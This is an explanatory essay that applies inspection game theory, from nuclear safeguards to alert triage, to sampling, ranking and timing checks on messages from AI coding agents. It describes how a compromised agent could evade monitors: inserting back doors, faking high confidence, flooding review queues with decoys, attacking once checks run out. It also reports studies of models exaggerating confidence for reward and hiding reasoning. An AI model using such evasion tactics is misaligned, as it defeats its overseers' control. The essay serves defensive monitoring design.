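Nuclear inspectors plan for a state that could get enough material for a bomb by emptying a few containers or by taking a little from many. At a storage site, they compare a sample of the containers with the operator's declaration. The International Atomic Energy Agency calls a container a gross defect if all or most of its declared material is missing, a partial defect if a sizeable part is missing, and a bias defect if only a small fraction is. A simple radiation detector can reveal an empty container. Finding a partial defect takes a more accurate measurement, and finding a bias defect usually requires sending a sample of the material to a laboratory for chemical analysis.

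The more containers the state tampers with, the smaller the sample the inspectors need. If r of N items are bad and the inspector examines n of them at random with a perfect instrument, the chance of finding at least one bad item is

1 − (1 − r/N) × (1 − r/(N − 1)) × … × (1 − r/(N − n + 1)).

If an inspector checks 50 of 1,000 messages at random, the chance of checking at least one bad message is 5% if one is bad and 64.5% if 20 are. Raising that chance to 95% takes 950 checks if one message is bad, but only about 140 if 20 are.

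When an attacker spreads tampering over many items, a sample is more likely to include a tampered item, but the tampering in each item is harder to recognise. Suppose an attacker can do the same total harm with one crude message or 20 subtle ones. A quick check catches 80% of crude messages and 1% of subtle ones, while a deep check catches 90% of both. The budget covers 500 quick checks, 50 deep ones, or a mixture.

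| Checks among 1,000 messages | Chance of catching one crude message | Chance of catching at least one of 20 subtle messages |
|---|---|---|
| 500 quick | 40% | 10% |
| 50 deep | 5% | 60% |
| 350 quick and 15 deep | 29% | 29% |

An attacker who knows the policy will choose the plan with the lower chance. The mixture therefore guarantees 29%, while the other policies guarantee 10% and 5%.

A subtle theft from a nuclear store is small by definition, so a thief who wants enough material for a bomb has to commit many of them. A subtle attack through text may not need repeating, because one subtly altered line of code can open the same back door as a crude one. The mixture in the table has less than a 2% chance of catching a single subtle message, and even 50 deep checks have only a 4.5% chance. The reasoning behind safeguards sampling applies best to attacks that need repetition, such as copying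 a customer database out a few records at a time.

### Different tests for different classes

Airports screen every passenger but must choose which tests each one gets. Brown, Sinha and colleagues (2016) introduced threat screening games for this problem in *One Size Does Not Fit All*. The screening agency sorts passengers into classes, for example by assessed risk and flight, and sets the probability that a passenger in each class gets each combination of tests. Each test can handle a limited number of people in a given period and detects some weapons better than others. The attacker responds by choosing a flight and a method of attack. Finding the agency's best strategy is NP-hard.

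The software company could treat its messages the same way. Suppose 100 of 1,000 messages are final writes, each worth 10 to an attacker, and the other 900 are worth 1 each. Every message gets a quick check that catches 30% of bad messages, and the company can also run 100 deep checks that catch 90%. If the two checks err independently, together they catch 93%. If the company gives all the deep checks to the final writes, the attacker's expected gain is 0.7 from any bad message, whether or not it is a final write. If it spreads them evenly over all messages, the expected gain from a bad final write rises to 6.4.

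This only works if the attacker cannot choose the class. A passenger has little control over an assessed risk level, but a compromised coder might be able to label a dangerous write as routine.

### False alarms change the game

Avenhaus adds false alarms to the treaty model whose threshold for compliance appeared above. A false accusation harms both the inspector and the state that kept the treaty. With g, L and d as in the earlier formulas, let a be the false-alarm rate and F the cost of a false alarm to a party that behaved. If the inspector always checks, behaving pays better than cheating when

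d > (g + aF) / (g + L).

False alarms raise the detection rate that deterrence requires, because they make good behaviour less rewarding.

Meeting this condition does not yet produce compliance. Suppose the inspector has one test with fixed error rates and can only use it or leave it. Used on a party that is certain to comply, the test yields nothing but false alarms, so the inspector would rather not use it, and the other party would then cheat. The outcome is a mixed equilibrium even if the test is free to run. If catching a bad message averts harm worth h and a false alarm costs the inspector k, the attack rate q satisfies

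1/q = 1 + hd / (ka).

With h = 100, k = 10, a detection rate of 50% and a false-alarm rate of 2%, the attacker makes 0.4% of messages bad. If the false-alarm rate rises to 10%, this share increases to 2%, because the test is then worth using only if attacks are more common.

*Game Theoretical Analysis of Material Accountancy* (Avenhaus and Zamir, 1994) shows that even when the inspector of a nuclear plant always collects the data and decides only whether to raise an alarm, there is no equilibrium in which the plant's operator is certain to comply.

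In Avenhaus's model, the inspector restores compliance by announcing the test. The inspector always checks, but first chooses how suspicious a result must be to trigger an alarm and credibly announces that threshold. Lowering the threshold raises both the detection rate and the false-alarm rate. Once the threshold is low enough to deter cheating, lowering it further only adds false alarms, so the inspector's best choice is the lowest false-alarm rate that still deters cheating.

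Suppose, for example, that the detection rate is the square root of the false-alarm rate. An inspector who accepts a 1% false-alarm rate then catches 10% of bad messages, and one who accepts 25% catches half. If g and F both equal 1, the inspector has to announce the following rates.

| Attacker's loss L when caught | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | False alarms per 1,000 harmless messages |
|---|---|---|---|
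| 19 | 5.0% | 0.25% | 2.5 |
| 9 | 10.1% | 1.0% | 10 |
| 3 | 26.8% | 7.2% | 72 |
| 2 | 38.2% | 14.6% | 146 |

An inspector who can impose only weak penalties has to accept more false alarms to deter cheating. At a loss of 2, the company would have to stop about one harmless message in seven to keep its coder honest. This policy, like an announced checking rate, is hardest to keep when it works, because every alarm is then false and somebody will want to raise the threshold.

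Avenhaus and Okada (1992), in *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games*, write that various international safeguards systems announce the inspection procedure in advance. They extend the model to a series of measurements. If neither side cares when detection happens, only the error rates of the whole series matter, and the inspector doesn't need to raise an alarm before the end. If delay matters to both sides, then under some further assumptions the inspector can judge a test by how long it runs on average before an alarm, both when the other party behaves and when it cheats. For example, a monitor that flags 2% of harmless messages runs for an average of 50 messages before its first false alarm, and that figure is more useful than the 2% for planning a 200-message run.

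### Adding up weak evidence

An inspector can sometimes catch more attacks at the same false-alarm rate by judging several results together. In material accountancy, the inspector raises an alarm when the gap between a plant's books and its stock exceeds a threshold. Suppose a thief wants to take four times the standard deviation of one period's measurement error, either all in one of four periods or a quarter in each. The errors are independent across periods, and the inspector accepts a 5% chance of at least one false alarm over the four periods.

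| Test | Theft in one period | Theft in four equal parts |
|---|---|---|
| Each period tested separately | 96% | 37% |
| Total gap over all four periods | 64% | 64% |

A thief who faces separate tests will spread the theft across them, so a single test on the total gives a better guarantee of detection. Avenhaus and Zamir find that this cumulative test is the inspector's equilibrium strategy when the time of detection does not matter and the usual statistical assumptions about measurement error hold.

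By analogy, the software company could add up the suspicion scores of everything its coder writes during a run. A back door split into four slightly odd pieces might then trigger an alarm that no single piece would. However, a judge model's errors may not cancel out over time, as measurement errors in a plant partly do. An honest coder with an unusual style could score a little too high on every write and end up with a large total.

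### Checking one claim in four

Agents can also make checking take less work by sending messages in a form that is easy to check. Bańka and Chudziak (2026) tried this in *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* with two agents, both running on GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model. A trader proposed a trade, and a risk manager approved or rejected it. The trader knew whether the trade was meant to hedge a risk or to speculate. In about half of the episodes, the trade was a permitted hedge that came within 8% of the risk limits, so the risk manager could not tell from the trade alone that it was allowed.

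In one condition, the trader submitted only the trade. In the other, it added a short text and four claims in a fixed format about its intent, its confidence, and whether the trade stayed within each of two risk limits. The risk manager audited each proposal with a set probability, comparing some or all of the claims with the truth. Each setting ran for 1,000 episodes, in five batches of 200.

Without the claims, the risk manager approved about 9% of the borderline trades when it never audited and none when it always audited. With them, it approved more than 96% at every audit rate. The experimenters then fixed the audit probability at 30% and varied how many of the four claims, chosen at random, each audit checked.

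| Claims checked per audit | Audits that failed | Approved trades that broke the limits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0.6% |
| 2 | 22% | 1.2% |
| 4 | 26% | 1.0% |

Bańka and Chudziak conclude that the prospect of a random spot check was enough to discipline the trader throughout its report. Their figures do not support that explanation well, because bad approvals were also below 1% when the risk manager never audited, which left little misbehaviour to deter. Their measure of the two agents' joint payoff was highest at audit rates of 0% or 10% and fell slightly at higher rates.

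The payoffs support the same conclusion. Bańka and Chudziak tried three combinations of a reward for an approval and a penalty for a detected lie. Ignoring the small cost of writing reports, the deterrence formula above implies that lying stops being worthwhile in these settings once the chance of detection reaches 33%, 67% and 20% respectively. Since only 30% of reports were audited, a trader that followed its payoffs should have lied in the first two settings. Yet bad approvals were only 0.2% and 0.4% in those settings, and 0% in the third. Probably either GPT-4.1 was not calculating its advantage, or the risk manager's rule of rejecting borderline proposals without proper claims was preventing most bad approvals.

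It is also puzzling that the table shows no failures for one-claim audits. If a quarter of full audits found at least one fault, an audit of one random claim should have found a fault at least 6% of the time, or about 20 times in roughly 300 audits. Bańka and Chudziak point out that checking fewer claims gives fewer chances to find a fault, but that explains only a lower rate, not the complete absence of failures. Either the trader reported differently in that setting or the one-claim audits missed faults that the larger audits could detect.

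They acknowledge that their audits had perfect access to the truth, that the agents never met twice, and that they used one model and one set of prompts. They also did not test free text without the structured claims. Still, the experiment supports designing reports to include a few checkable statements, which let an overcautious reviewer approve good work. The software company could require its coder to list the files it changed and the libraries it added, which a simple program can verify.

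### A cheap screen in front of an expensive one

An inspector that can screen everything quickly may not have to choose at random what to check deeply. In the first example of this section, the quick check blocked a message only when the evidence was strong, so it caught only 30% of bad messages. Suppose the company lowers the threshold until the check flags 80% of bad messages and 10% of harmless ones. Each flag now only sends the message to a deep check. If it blocked the message, that many false alarms would be intolerable.

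Screening 1,000 messages uses 1,000 units of the budget, and deep checks on the 100 or so that the screen flags use another 1,000. If the two checks err independently, the company catches 72% of bad messages, compared with 37% when it used the same budget for deep checks without screening first. Screening also reduces false alarms. A deep check that wrongly flags 1% of harmless messages would raise ten false alarms if applied to the whole run, but only one if applied to the tenth that the screen flags.

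Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, has built such a system to stop users from getting help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) first compared an older system, which judged prompts and answers separately, with a classifier that read each answer together with its prompt. The new classifier cost about 50% more to run, but paid testers found serious weaknesses about half as often (2 in 226,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000).

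To reduce the cost, they put a smaller classifier, about a third as expensive, in front of the main one. It read everything and passed on about 10%. The second stage therefore cost about 0.3 times as much as the first, which made up roughly 77% of the total. Testers found 5 serious weaknesses in 569,000 attempts, almost the same rate as with the single classifier, although such small counts make the comparison rough. With a lot of effort and automated tools, expert testers outside the paid programme did find methods that worked on every target question. The whole system cost 5.4 times less than the single classifier, but a newer version of the main classifier accounted for a factor of three, so staging produced only part of the saving.

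The first stage used most of the computation, so further savings had to come from there. Cunningham and colleagues replaced it with a linear probe, a simple formula applied to the numbers a model computes internally while it writes. Because the model already produces these numbers, the probe adds almost no computation. The final system used about one-fortieth as much computation as the single classifier and flagged 0.05% of real traffic, down from 0.38% for the older system. In more than 1,700 hours of testing, nobody found a method that drew detailed answers to all the target questions. A company that rents its models through a provider's interface usually cannot see their internal numbers, so it would have to rely on the provider for such a probe.

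The classifiers guard conversations with users, and no test involved messages between agents. Staging should also work for those messages, but its main weakness carries over too. Messages that pass the first stage never reach the second, so a compromised coder that learns to write back doors the screen always passes will escape the deep check, however accurate it is. The company can limit this by sending a random share of the passed messages to deep review. If that share is 5% and deep checks catch 90% of back doors, the coder would face a 4.5% chance of being caught for each one it writes.

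### When a monitor reads everything

OpenAI reported in March 2026 that it monitored 99.9% of its internal coding agents' traffic. The monitor, GPT-5.4 Thinking, was OpenAI's most capable model at the time and read the agents' full conversations, including their actions and written reasoning. Coverage and fairly deep machine review were therefore no longer scarce for OpenAI. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, the system covered tens of millions of agent runs in five months and raised about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts, many of them from OpenAI's own deliberate tests. No alerts reached the highest severity level. The moderate-severity alerts averaged roughly seven a day, few enough for people to investigate properly.

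A low number of alerts may mean that the agents behaved well or that the monitor missed misbehavior. OpenAI also reported that the monitor flagged every incident that employees had reported. That is an easy test, because an incident an employee noticed was probably not well hidden. The monitor reviewed work after the fact, so it could expose a back door in the repository but not stop an agent from adding it.

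monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026), in *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, propose that independent evaluators work inside AI developers and test the claims made for such monitors one at a time. One claim is that monitors cover every internal use of agents. Another is that they would detect an agent operating outside the developer's control, and a third is that the monitors themselves deserve trust. Evidence of full coverage says nothing about the other two. A monitor built from the same model as the agents could share their blind spots or, if the model is misaligned, decline to report them.

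The detection rate may also be falling. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, a report from the UK's AI Security Institute, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that many of the properties that make it possible to catch a misbehaving model are weakening, some faster than they had expected. Recent models can solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning, and they are better at leaving specified things out of that reasoning when told to. They also more often escaped weakly protected test environments without alerting a monitor that saw only their actions.

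The decline is uneven. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, reports that the monitor still caught almost all escapes that required the most complex actions. The institute considers monitoring useful, above all where misbehaviour is hard to hide or takes long reasoning. For the software company, this favours checking for actions an attack requires, such as adding a library or contacting an unknown server, over relying on the coder's own account of its reasons.

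An inspector that already reads everything cannot make up for a weaker check by reading more. If its detection rate falls from 50% to 25%, the penalty needed to deter an attacker rises from one to three times the gain from a successful attack. Without such a penalty, the share of attacks that get through rises from 50% to 75%.

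## Aiming checks by scores an attacker can influence

An inspector who can't check every message deeply usually checks the ones that look most doubtful. The inspector may judge this by the agent's stated confidence, a judge model's suspicion score or a measure of how unusual the message is. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction* (2026) proposes a typical rule for questions that several AI agents try to settle. If the agents agree with high confidence, the system accepts their answer. Otherwise, a person reviews it. The system accepted answers to 47% of the questions, and 97.87% of those answers were right.

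### Ranking needs the right order

*Proxy Confidence* (2026) shows how well score-based checking can work against errors that nobody has disguised. The method uses a second model to score an agent's tool calls, because customers often cannot see the probabilities inside the agent's own model. In one test, the researchers corrupted one call in each run and allowed one check. Checking the lowest-scoring call repaired the error 92% of the time on one set of tasks and 65% on another, compared with 42% and 40% for a call picked at random. The success rates for random checks suggest that the runs had only two or three calls, so the advantage might be larger in longer runs.

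Suppose the inspector can check a share b of the messages, and ranking them by score puts a share r of the bad ones within the part it checks. If a check never misses, ranking catches a share r of the bad messages and random checking catches a share b, so ranking is better when r exceeds b. The scores need not be accurate, as long as they put the messages in a useful order. For example, if every agent overstates its confidence by 20 points, the order doesn't change and the inspector still checks the same messages.

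Ranking messages by reported confidence fails when agents are overconfident to different degrees. Suppose the coder always reports 95% confidence but is right only 80% of the time, while the analyst reports 70% and is right 95% of the time. Each sends 100 messages, and the inspector has 50 checks. An inspector who checks the least confident messages uses all 50 checks on the analyst and finds 2.5 errors on average, while random checks would find 6.25.

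Such reversals happen in practice. Armstrong (2026), in *MARGIN*, cites evidence that on hard tasks, models tend to state higher confidence when they are wrong than when they are right. *Does confidence gating work*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, examined 2,004 decisions by two older models, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Confidence was a meaningful signal on structured question answering but of little value on SWE-bench Verified, which tests how well models fix bugs in real software. The software company should therefore be wary of using its coder's stated confidence to decide which code to review, even if it faces no attacker.

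### When the attacker sets the score

A compromised coder can attach any confidence score to a back door. If the inspector checks only the least confident tenth of messages, the coder can avoid inspection by reporting 99% confidence. Checking a random tenth of messages instead would give the inspector a 10% chance of examining the back door.

Ranking can still be better than random checking. If that tenth contains 60% of the honest errors, ranking prevents more total harm as long as honest errors cause more than a sixth of the harm. If a back door does 100 times as much harm as an honest error, random checking becomes better when attacks make up more than about one in 21 bad messages.

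An attacker can also raise the scores of other messages. A hundred odd-looking but harmless messages could fill a 100-place review list and push a bad one off. Flooding also worsens the approval fatigue described earlier, and *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that a guard therefore has to limit how much it escalates to people. A limit protects the reviewers' attention, but it does not ensure that they read the bad message.

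### Do agents exaggerate when it pays?

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, tested whether models change their stated confidence when it affects their payoff. Six agents, running on two small Qwen models and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, each proposed material in answer to 200 web search queries. A coordinator would pass on the two proposals with the highest stated confidence. The researchers kept each proposal and its supporting evidence the same, then asked the same model to restate its confidence under different payoffs.

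| Payoff described to the agent | Average change in stated confidence | Eligible agents that crossed the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0% |
| Reward for being selected | +0.218 | 95.8% |
| Reward for being selected and a score for accuracy | +0.070 | 51.6% |

The accuracy score reduced the exaggeration but did not remove it, because crossing the cutoff brings the whole reward for selection at once, while a small exaggeration brings only a very small penalty. If the reward is 0.04 and the penalty for overstating confidence by d is d², any exaggeration below 0.2 that secures selection yields a net gain.

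Zhou and colleagues propose audited pivot scoring as a remedy. It deducts from an agent's reward both the value of being selected and what the others lose when the agent takes a place. It also rewards selected proposals that turn out to be relevant, and scores every audited report for accuracy. The platform fixes the audit probabilities before the agents report and draws the audits afterwards, from both selected and unselected proposals. An agent therefore cannot change its chance of an audit by stating a different confidence. The platform weights each audited result by the inverse of its audit probability, so at an audit rate of 10% a result counts ten times. This keeps the average reward the same as if the platform audited everything.

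Under the model's assumptions, an honest report is the agent's only best response. In a second experiment, the agents could use a tool that calculated the expected payoff of each possible report. With a plain accuracy score, 75.3% crossed the cutoff, compared with 0.8% under audited pivot scoring. The rate was 2.1% under a simpler scheme that only cancelled the selection reward and scored accuracy, so most of the improvement came from removing the reason to exaggerate. Rare audits also make the payments vary more. At an audit rate of 10%, more than half of the rounds had no audit, and the variance of the payments was 15 to 30 times that under full auditing.

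These agents exaggerated to be selected, not to escape a check, so the link to checking is only an analogy. But in a pipeline, high reported confidence would help an agent do both. The agents were also told what they stood to gain, so the experiment shows that models can exaggerate in response to an incentive, but not how often they do so unprompted. The proof assumes that the platform knows and controls every benefit of being selected, and that assumption would fail for an outsider who wants a back door in the company's product.

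The audit policies for benefit claimants described earlier suggest the opposite of the usual rule. In the model of Das and colleagues, the audit rate needed to deter a false claim rises with the claim's payout. If messages with high stated confidence skip review, an attacker gains by claiming high confidence, so the inspector has to audit some of those messages.

### Measuring errors and catching attackers

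Inspectors also check messages to learn how often their agents go wrong. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, estimate a model's accuracy by dividing its answers into groups by stated confidence, checking a random sample from each group, and weighting each group's accuracy by its size. The estimate is correct on average even if the confidence figures are badly wrong, because they only determine which group an answer belongs to.

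A test of the method used GPT-5.5, which correctly answered 80.54% of the questions in MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test. Each of 5,000 simulated samples used the correct answers to only 200 questions. The typical error of the estimate was 4.56 percentage points when each confidence group got the same number of checks, but 2.46 when larger groups got proportionally more. An ideal division, which requires information a real auditor wouldn't have, reduced the error only to 2.41. By the standard formula, a plain random sample of 200 answers would have an error of about 2.8 points. Equal division was therefore worse than ignoring confidence, because most answers fell into one high-confidence group that got too few checks.

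The best sample for measuring errors differs from the best one for finding them. Suppose a run has 900 messages with high stated confidence, of which 1% are wrong, and 100 with low stated confidence, of which half are wrong. The inspector can check 100 messages, and the checks are perfect. The last column shows how often the inspector examines a back door that the attacker has labelled as high-confidence.

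| Policy | Checks on confident and doubtful messages | Errors found | Typical error in the estimated error rate | Coverage of the disguised back door |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check the most doubtful | 0 and 100 | 50 | No estimate | 0% |
| Measure most precisely | 64 and 36 | 18.6 | 1.3 points | 7.1% |
| Equal coverage | 90 and 10 | 5.9 | 1.8 points | 10% |

The most precise sample puts extra checks where right and wrong answers are most evenly mixed, which leaves fewer for the high-confidence messages where the attacker hides. Unlike the coverage formulas above, none of the three policies accounts for what a message is worth to the attacker.

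A limit on the share of errors that escape review has a similar weakness, because it doesn't account for how much harm each error does. *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (2026) presents a method that keeps this share below a chosen level, apart from a small allowance that shrinks over time. The method assumes nothing about the data or the quality of the confidence scores, but it assumes that the auditor is always right. With a limit of 5%, two out of 40 errors may still escape, and one of them could be the back door.

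### Alert queues in computer security

Security teams face the same problem with alerts. *Get Your Workload in Order* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2018) describes Vanderbilt University Medical Center, where staff opened patient records about 1.8 million times on a workday and triggered more than 30,000 alerts. Its privacy officers could investigate only a small fraction. If they start with the most serious type of alert, a dishonest employee who knows this can choose a violation that triggers a less serious one.

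The software company might get ten alerts a day about new libraries and ten about large changes to customer records, but have time to investigate only ten in total. A malicious library is worth 20 to an attacker and a falsified record 10. If the company always investigates libraries first, the attacker falsifies a record and gains 10. If it puts libraries first on two days out of three, chosen at random, either attack gains the attacker 6.67 on average.

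The earlier method for messages of unequal value would give the same probabilities. Alert games add uncertainty about how many alerts will arrive. On a day with 30 library alerts, a company that puts libraries first won't get to the records. Yan and colleagues therefore let the auditor choose both the probability of using each order and a fixed cap on the effort spent on each type. Finding the best policy is NP-hard even with only one possible order, so they search for a good approximation.

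They tested it on 28 workdays of the hospital's access logs. The seven alert types, which included staff opening the records of colleagues, neighbours or people with the same surname, averaged about 420 alerts a day in total. With a budget of 90 investigations, about a fifth of the daily alerts, the auditor's loss fell to zero because no employee in the model still found a violation worthwhile. Investigating alerts in a fixed order of severity did very poorly. Choosing an order at random, with the same caps, was also much worse than using the calculated odds.

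The researchers chose the attackers' gains and penalties themselves and assumed that attackers were fully rational and knew the policy. The result shows how much a better order can achieve in the game, but it doesn't show that checking a fifth of the alerts would deter real employees.

*Finding Needles in a Moving Haystack* (Tong, Laszka and colleagues, 2019) lets both sides adapt over time. The attacker sees which alerts are waiting, knows the defender's policy and past investigations, and can launch several attacks in each period. The defender sees only the waiting alerts. The method starts with a few policies for each side and finds the equilibrium among them. It then uses reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) to find each side's best response to the other's mixed strategy, adds these responses to the policies, and repeats. The result is a mixed strategy that depends on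 which alerts are waiting.

One experiment used recorded network traffic and Suricata, a widely used program that detects intrusions and assigns a priority to each type of alert. The researchers scaled up the harmless traffic until it produced about 92,000 false alerts every half hour. In some tests, the defender could investigate only 1,000 of them. Two types with the highest priority accounted for about 48,000 of the false alerts, so a defender who followed the priorities would never reach the rest. Password-guessing attacks triggered only one of the seven alert types in the game, a lower-priority one, so an attacker could guess passwords without risk.

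The learned policy did 50% better than dividing the budget evenly among alert types, which itself did much better than following Suricata's priorities. Part of the gain came from looking for an attack among the rarest type of alert it triggers. One simulated break-in triggered 710 alerts of a type that averaged 7,200 false alerts, and 862 of a type that averaged 1,600. Investigating a random alert would therefore find the attack 9% of the time for the first type and 35% for the second. For the software company, this favours investigating the rarer alerts an attack triggers, even if another alert seems more serious.

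In a second experiment, on credit card fraud, the learned policy typically did at least 25% better than the alternatives. Two earlier game-theoretic methods sometimes did worse than an even split because they planned for only one period at a time. But one of them beat the learned policy by 8% to 13% against a crude attacker who always tried the most damaging fraud first. Tong and colleagues simulated all the attackers, and none was a language model.

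### Reserving some checks for chance

The company can keep most of the benefit of ranking and still check messages that look safe. Let N be the number of messages in a run and B the number of checks. The inspector draws R checks at random from the messages that do not rank near the top, and uses the other B − R on those that do. A message with a good score then faces coverage of R / (N − B + R). To raise this coverage to p, the inspector has to reserve

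R = p(N − B) / (1 − p).

Suppose a run has 1,000 messages, 20 of them honest errors, and the inspector has 100 perfect checks. The 50 most suspicious messages contain 8 of the errors, the top 80 contain 11, and the top 100 contain 12. The attacker can give a bad message any suspicion score.

| Ranked checks | Random checks | Honest errors found | Chance of catching the disguised message |
|---|---|---|---|
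| 100 | 0 | 12.0 | 0% |
| 80 | 20 | 11.2 | 2.2% |
| 50 | 50 | 8.6 | 5.3% |
| 0 | 100 | 2.0 | 10% |

The first 20 random checks sacrifice little because they replace the least productive ranked checks. They are worthwhile if the expected harm from disguised attacks in a run exceeds the harm from about 37 honest errors. Going from 20 random checks to 50 is worthwhile only if the expected harm from disguised attacks exceeds that of about 83 honest errors.

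Whether a small reserve also deters attacks depends on the penalty. Under the earlier deterrence formula, 2% coverage, which takes 19 random checks, deters an attacker that loses 49 times as much from being caught as it gains from a success. If the loss is only nine times the gain, deterrence requires 10% coverage, and the reserve takes up the whole budget.

A reserve of random checks also limits the damage from flooding. If the attacker adds 100 decoys that fill all 80 ranked places, the 20 random checks still give each remaining message a 2% chance of being examined.

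The inspector can get more from the reserve by using facts the attacker cannot change to aim it. A compromised coder can misstate its confidence, but it cannot hide that a message is a write to the repository if the pipeline records where each message goes. If 40 of the 1,000 messages are final writes, 20 random checks restricted to those writes cover half of them. This leaves the other messages without random checks, which is reasonable if all serious harm has to pass through a final write and the check can recognise it there.

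If the inspector draws the reserve by giving each message a separate 2% chance of being checked, the number of checks varies from run to run, so the company needs some spare capacity in its budget. *Efficient Committed Budget for Implementing Target Audit Probability for Many Inspectees* studies the smallest budget that achieves a target audit probability when warning signs can influence the sample.

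Random checks also reveal what the scores miss. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) shows that an unbiased estimate from these checks requires a known, nonzero chance of auditing each item, independent draws, and correct human verdicts. The judge model's scores do not have to be accurate. If 20 random checks among 920 messages find one bad message, the inspector can estimate that about 46 are bad, though an estimate based on a single find is very uncertain.

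A clean result from a small sample proves little. If 20 random checks find nothing, up to 14% of the messages could still be bad, at the 95% confidence level. Fifty such runs would give 1,000 clean checks and lower that limit to about 0.3%, provided the rate of bad messages stayed the same. An attacker who sends one back door in those 50 runs has a rate of bad messages far below that limit.

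## Spreading a fixed number of checks over time

Checks in a real run happen one after another, and an attacker inside the pipeline may notice them. A compromised coder whose work has just come back from review can tell that the inspector has one check fewer left. In Dresher's game, the inspector has m checks to spread over n periods, and the violator may break the rule in one period. The violator can count the checks already used. In each period, the inspector decides whether to check at the same moment as the violator decides whether to violate. A check always finds a violation in its own period but never one from an earlier period. In the software company's pipeline, a period could be one message from the coder to the repository.

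### One stage at a time

The smallest case has two messages and one check. Let a successful attack be worth 1 to the attacker, and let b be the attacker's loss when caught, relative to that gain (L/g in the earlier formulas). Suppose the inspector checks the first message with probability p. Attacking at once earns the attacker (1 − p) − pb on average. Waiting earns p, because the second message is safe to attack only if the inspector has already used the check. If it hasn't, the attacker knows that a check is coming and behaves. The two options are equal when

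p = 1 / (2 + b).

The inspector checks the first message with probability one third when the penalty b is 1 and one eleventh when b is 9. The probability falls because, with a harsher penalty, a small risk of being caught is enough to discourage an immediate attack, and the inspector does better to save the check for the end.

The two-message result helps solve the case of three messages, still with one check and b = 1. If the inspector checks the first message with probability p, attacking it gives an expected gain of 1 − 2p. An attacker who waits gains 1 later if the inspector has used the check. Otherwise two messages and one check remain, and the attacker expects to gain 1/3. Attacking and waiting are equally good when 1 − 2p = p + (1 − p)/3, so p = 1/4 and the attacker expects to gain 1/2.

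Longer runs work the same way. If w(n, m) is the attacker's expected gain with n messages and m checks left, the inspector chooses p so that

(1 − p) − pb = p × w(n − 1, m − 1) + (1 − p) × w(n − 1, m).

The calculation starts from two cases. The attacker gains 1 when no checks are left, and 0 when enough are left to check every remaining message.

### The general solution

Von Stengel solved the recursion for any number of messages and checks. The inspector checks the next message with probability

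p = s(n − 1, m − 1) / s(n, m),

where s(n, m) is the sum of C(n, i) × b^(m − i) for i from 0 to m, and C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i items out of n. An attacker who plans one violation expects to gain C(n − 1, m) / s(n, m).

In a run of ten messages with two checks and b = 1, s(10, 2) = 1 + 10 + 45 = 56 and s(9, 1) = 10. The inspector therefore checks the first message with probability 10/56, and the attacker's expected payoff is 36/56. For b = 9, s(10, 2) = 81 + 90 + 45 = 216 and s(9, 1) = 18.

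| Penalty b | Chance of checking the first message | Attacker's expected gain | Chance of still having both checks for the last two messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 2% |
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.64 | 7% |
| 9 | 0.08 | 0.17 | 46% |

The last column assumes that the attacker behaves until then. Without a penalty, every pair of messages is equally likely to get the two checks. With a heavy penalty, the inspector saves its checks, and in nearly half of the runs it uses both at the end. The pattern is even clearer with a single check. At b = 9, each of the first nine messages has a 5% chance of being checked, and the tenth has a 53% chance.

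Avenhaus and Krieger extend the solution to checks that miss some violations. With a detection rate d, the attacker's average loss from attacking a checked message is db − (1 − d), which replaces b in the solution. For b = 9 and a detection rate of 50%, this loss is 4. The attacker's expected gain then rises from 0.17 to 0.36, and the inspector checks the first message 13% of the time. With the same b and a detection rate below 10%, even checking every message would not deter the attacker, so it is certain to attack at some point, and the inspector can only spread its checks evenly.

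### Violations the inspector never saw

An inspector that skips a message usually doesn't learn whether it was bad. The recursion seems to require this knowledge, because it treats the rest of the run as a new game after each message.

Dresher studied two cases in which the gap does no harm. If the attacker plans only one violation and has already succeeded, later checks make no difference, so the inspector can act as if the violation were still to come. If the attacker violates as often as possible, the inspector faces the same remaining game whatever happened in the skipped period. Dresher calculated the values of both games but not the checking probabilities. Von Stengel found that these probabilities are the same in both cases and for any number of planned violations in between. They also stay the same if the attacker gains more from some violations than others, for example when a final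 theft of plutonium completes the amount needed for a bomb.

The attacker still gains more by committing more violations. In the run of ten messages, an attacker who keeps violating until caught expects to gain 0.56 at b = 9, compared with 0.17 from a single planned violation.

The result assumes that the attacker can violate only once per period, that a detection ends the game, and that the attacker keeps the gains from earlier successes. It also requires the penalty to be the same multiple of the reward at stake each time. Von Stengel proves that if this multiple varies, the inspector's best plan depends on violations it hasn't seen.

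A pipeline could easily break the last condition. A company that catches its coder adding a back door will probably search the coder's earlier work and remove any others, so an attacker with past successes has more to lose. Suppose a run has three messages and one check, each success is worth 1, and a caught attacker loses 1 plus any earlier gain. If the inspector skips the first message, it should check the second with probability 1/4 if the first was bad and 1/3 if it was harmless. The inspector doesn't know which it was, so the formula no longer gives a single answer.

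### When the checks run out

In the ordinary equilibrium, the attacker sometimes violates while the inspector still has checks left. Von Stengel proves that if the inspector commits in advance to the same probabilities, the attacker complies while checks remain and violates once they run out. Commitment has a similar effect for a single message.

In the example with b = 9, the attacker's expected gain stays at 0.17, which is now the chance that the inspector uses its second check before the last message. The inspector benefits because it no longer faces attacks that it catches, which also harm it. If a caught attack does half as much harm to the inspector as a successful one, the inspector's expected loss falls from 0.89 to 0.17.

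Avenhaus and Krieger mention practitioners who expect a violator simply to wait for the last inspection. They reject this because waiting is not an equilibrium strategy in any of the games they study. Their point is compatible with von Stengel's theorem. An inspector that expects the attacker to wait would save its checks for the end and leave no safe message to attack, unless it had to follow an announced schedule.

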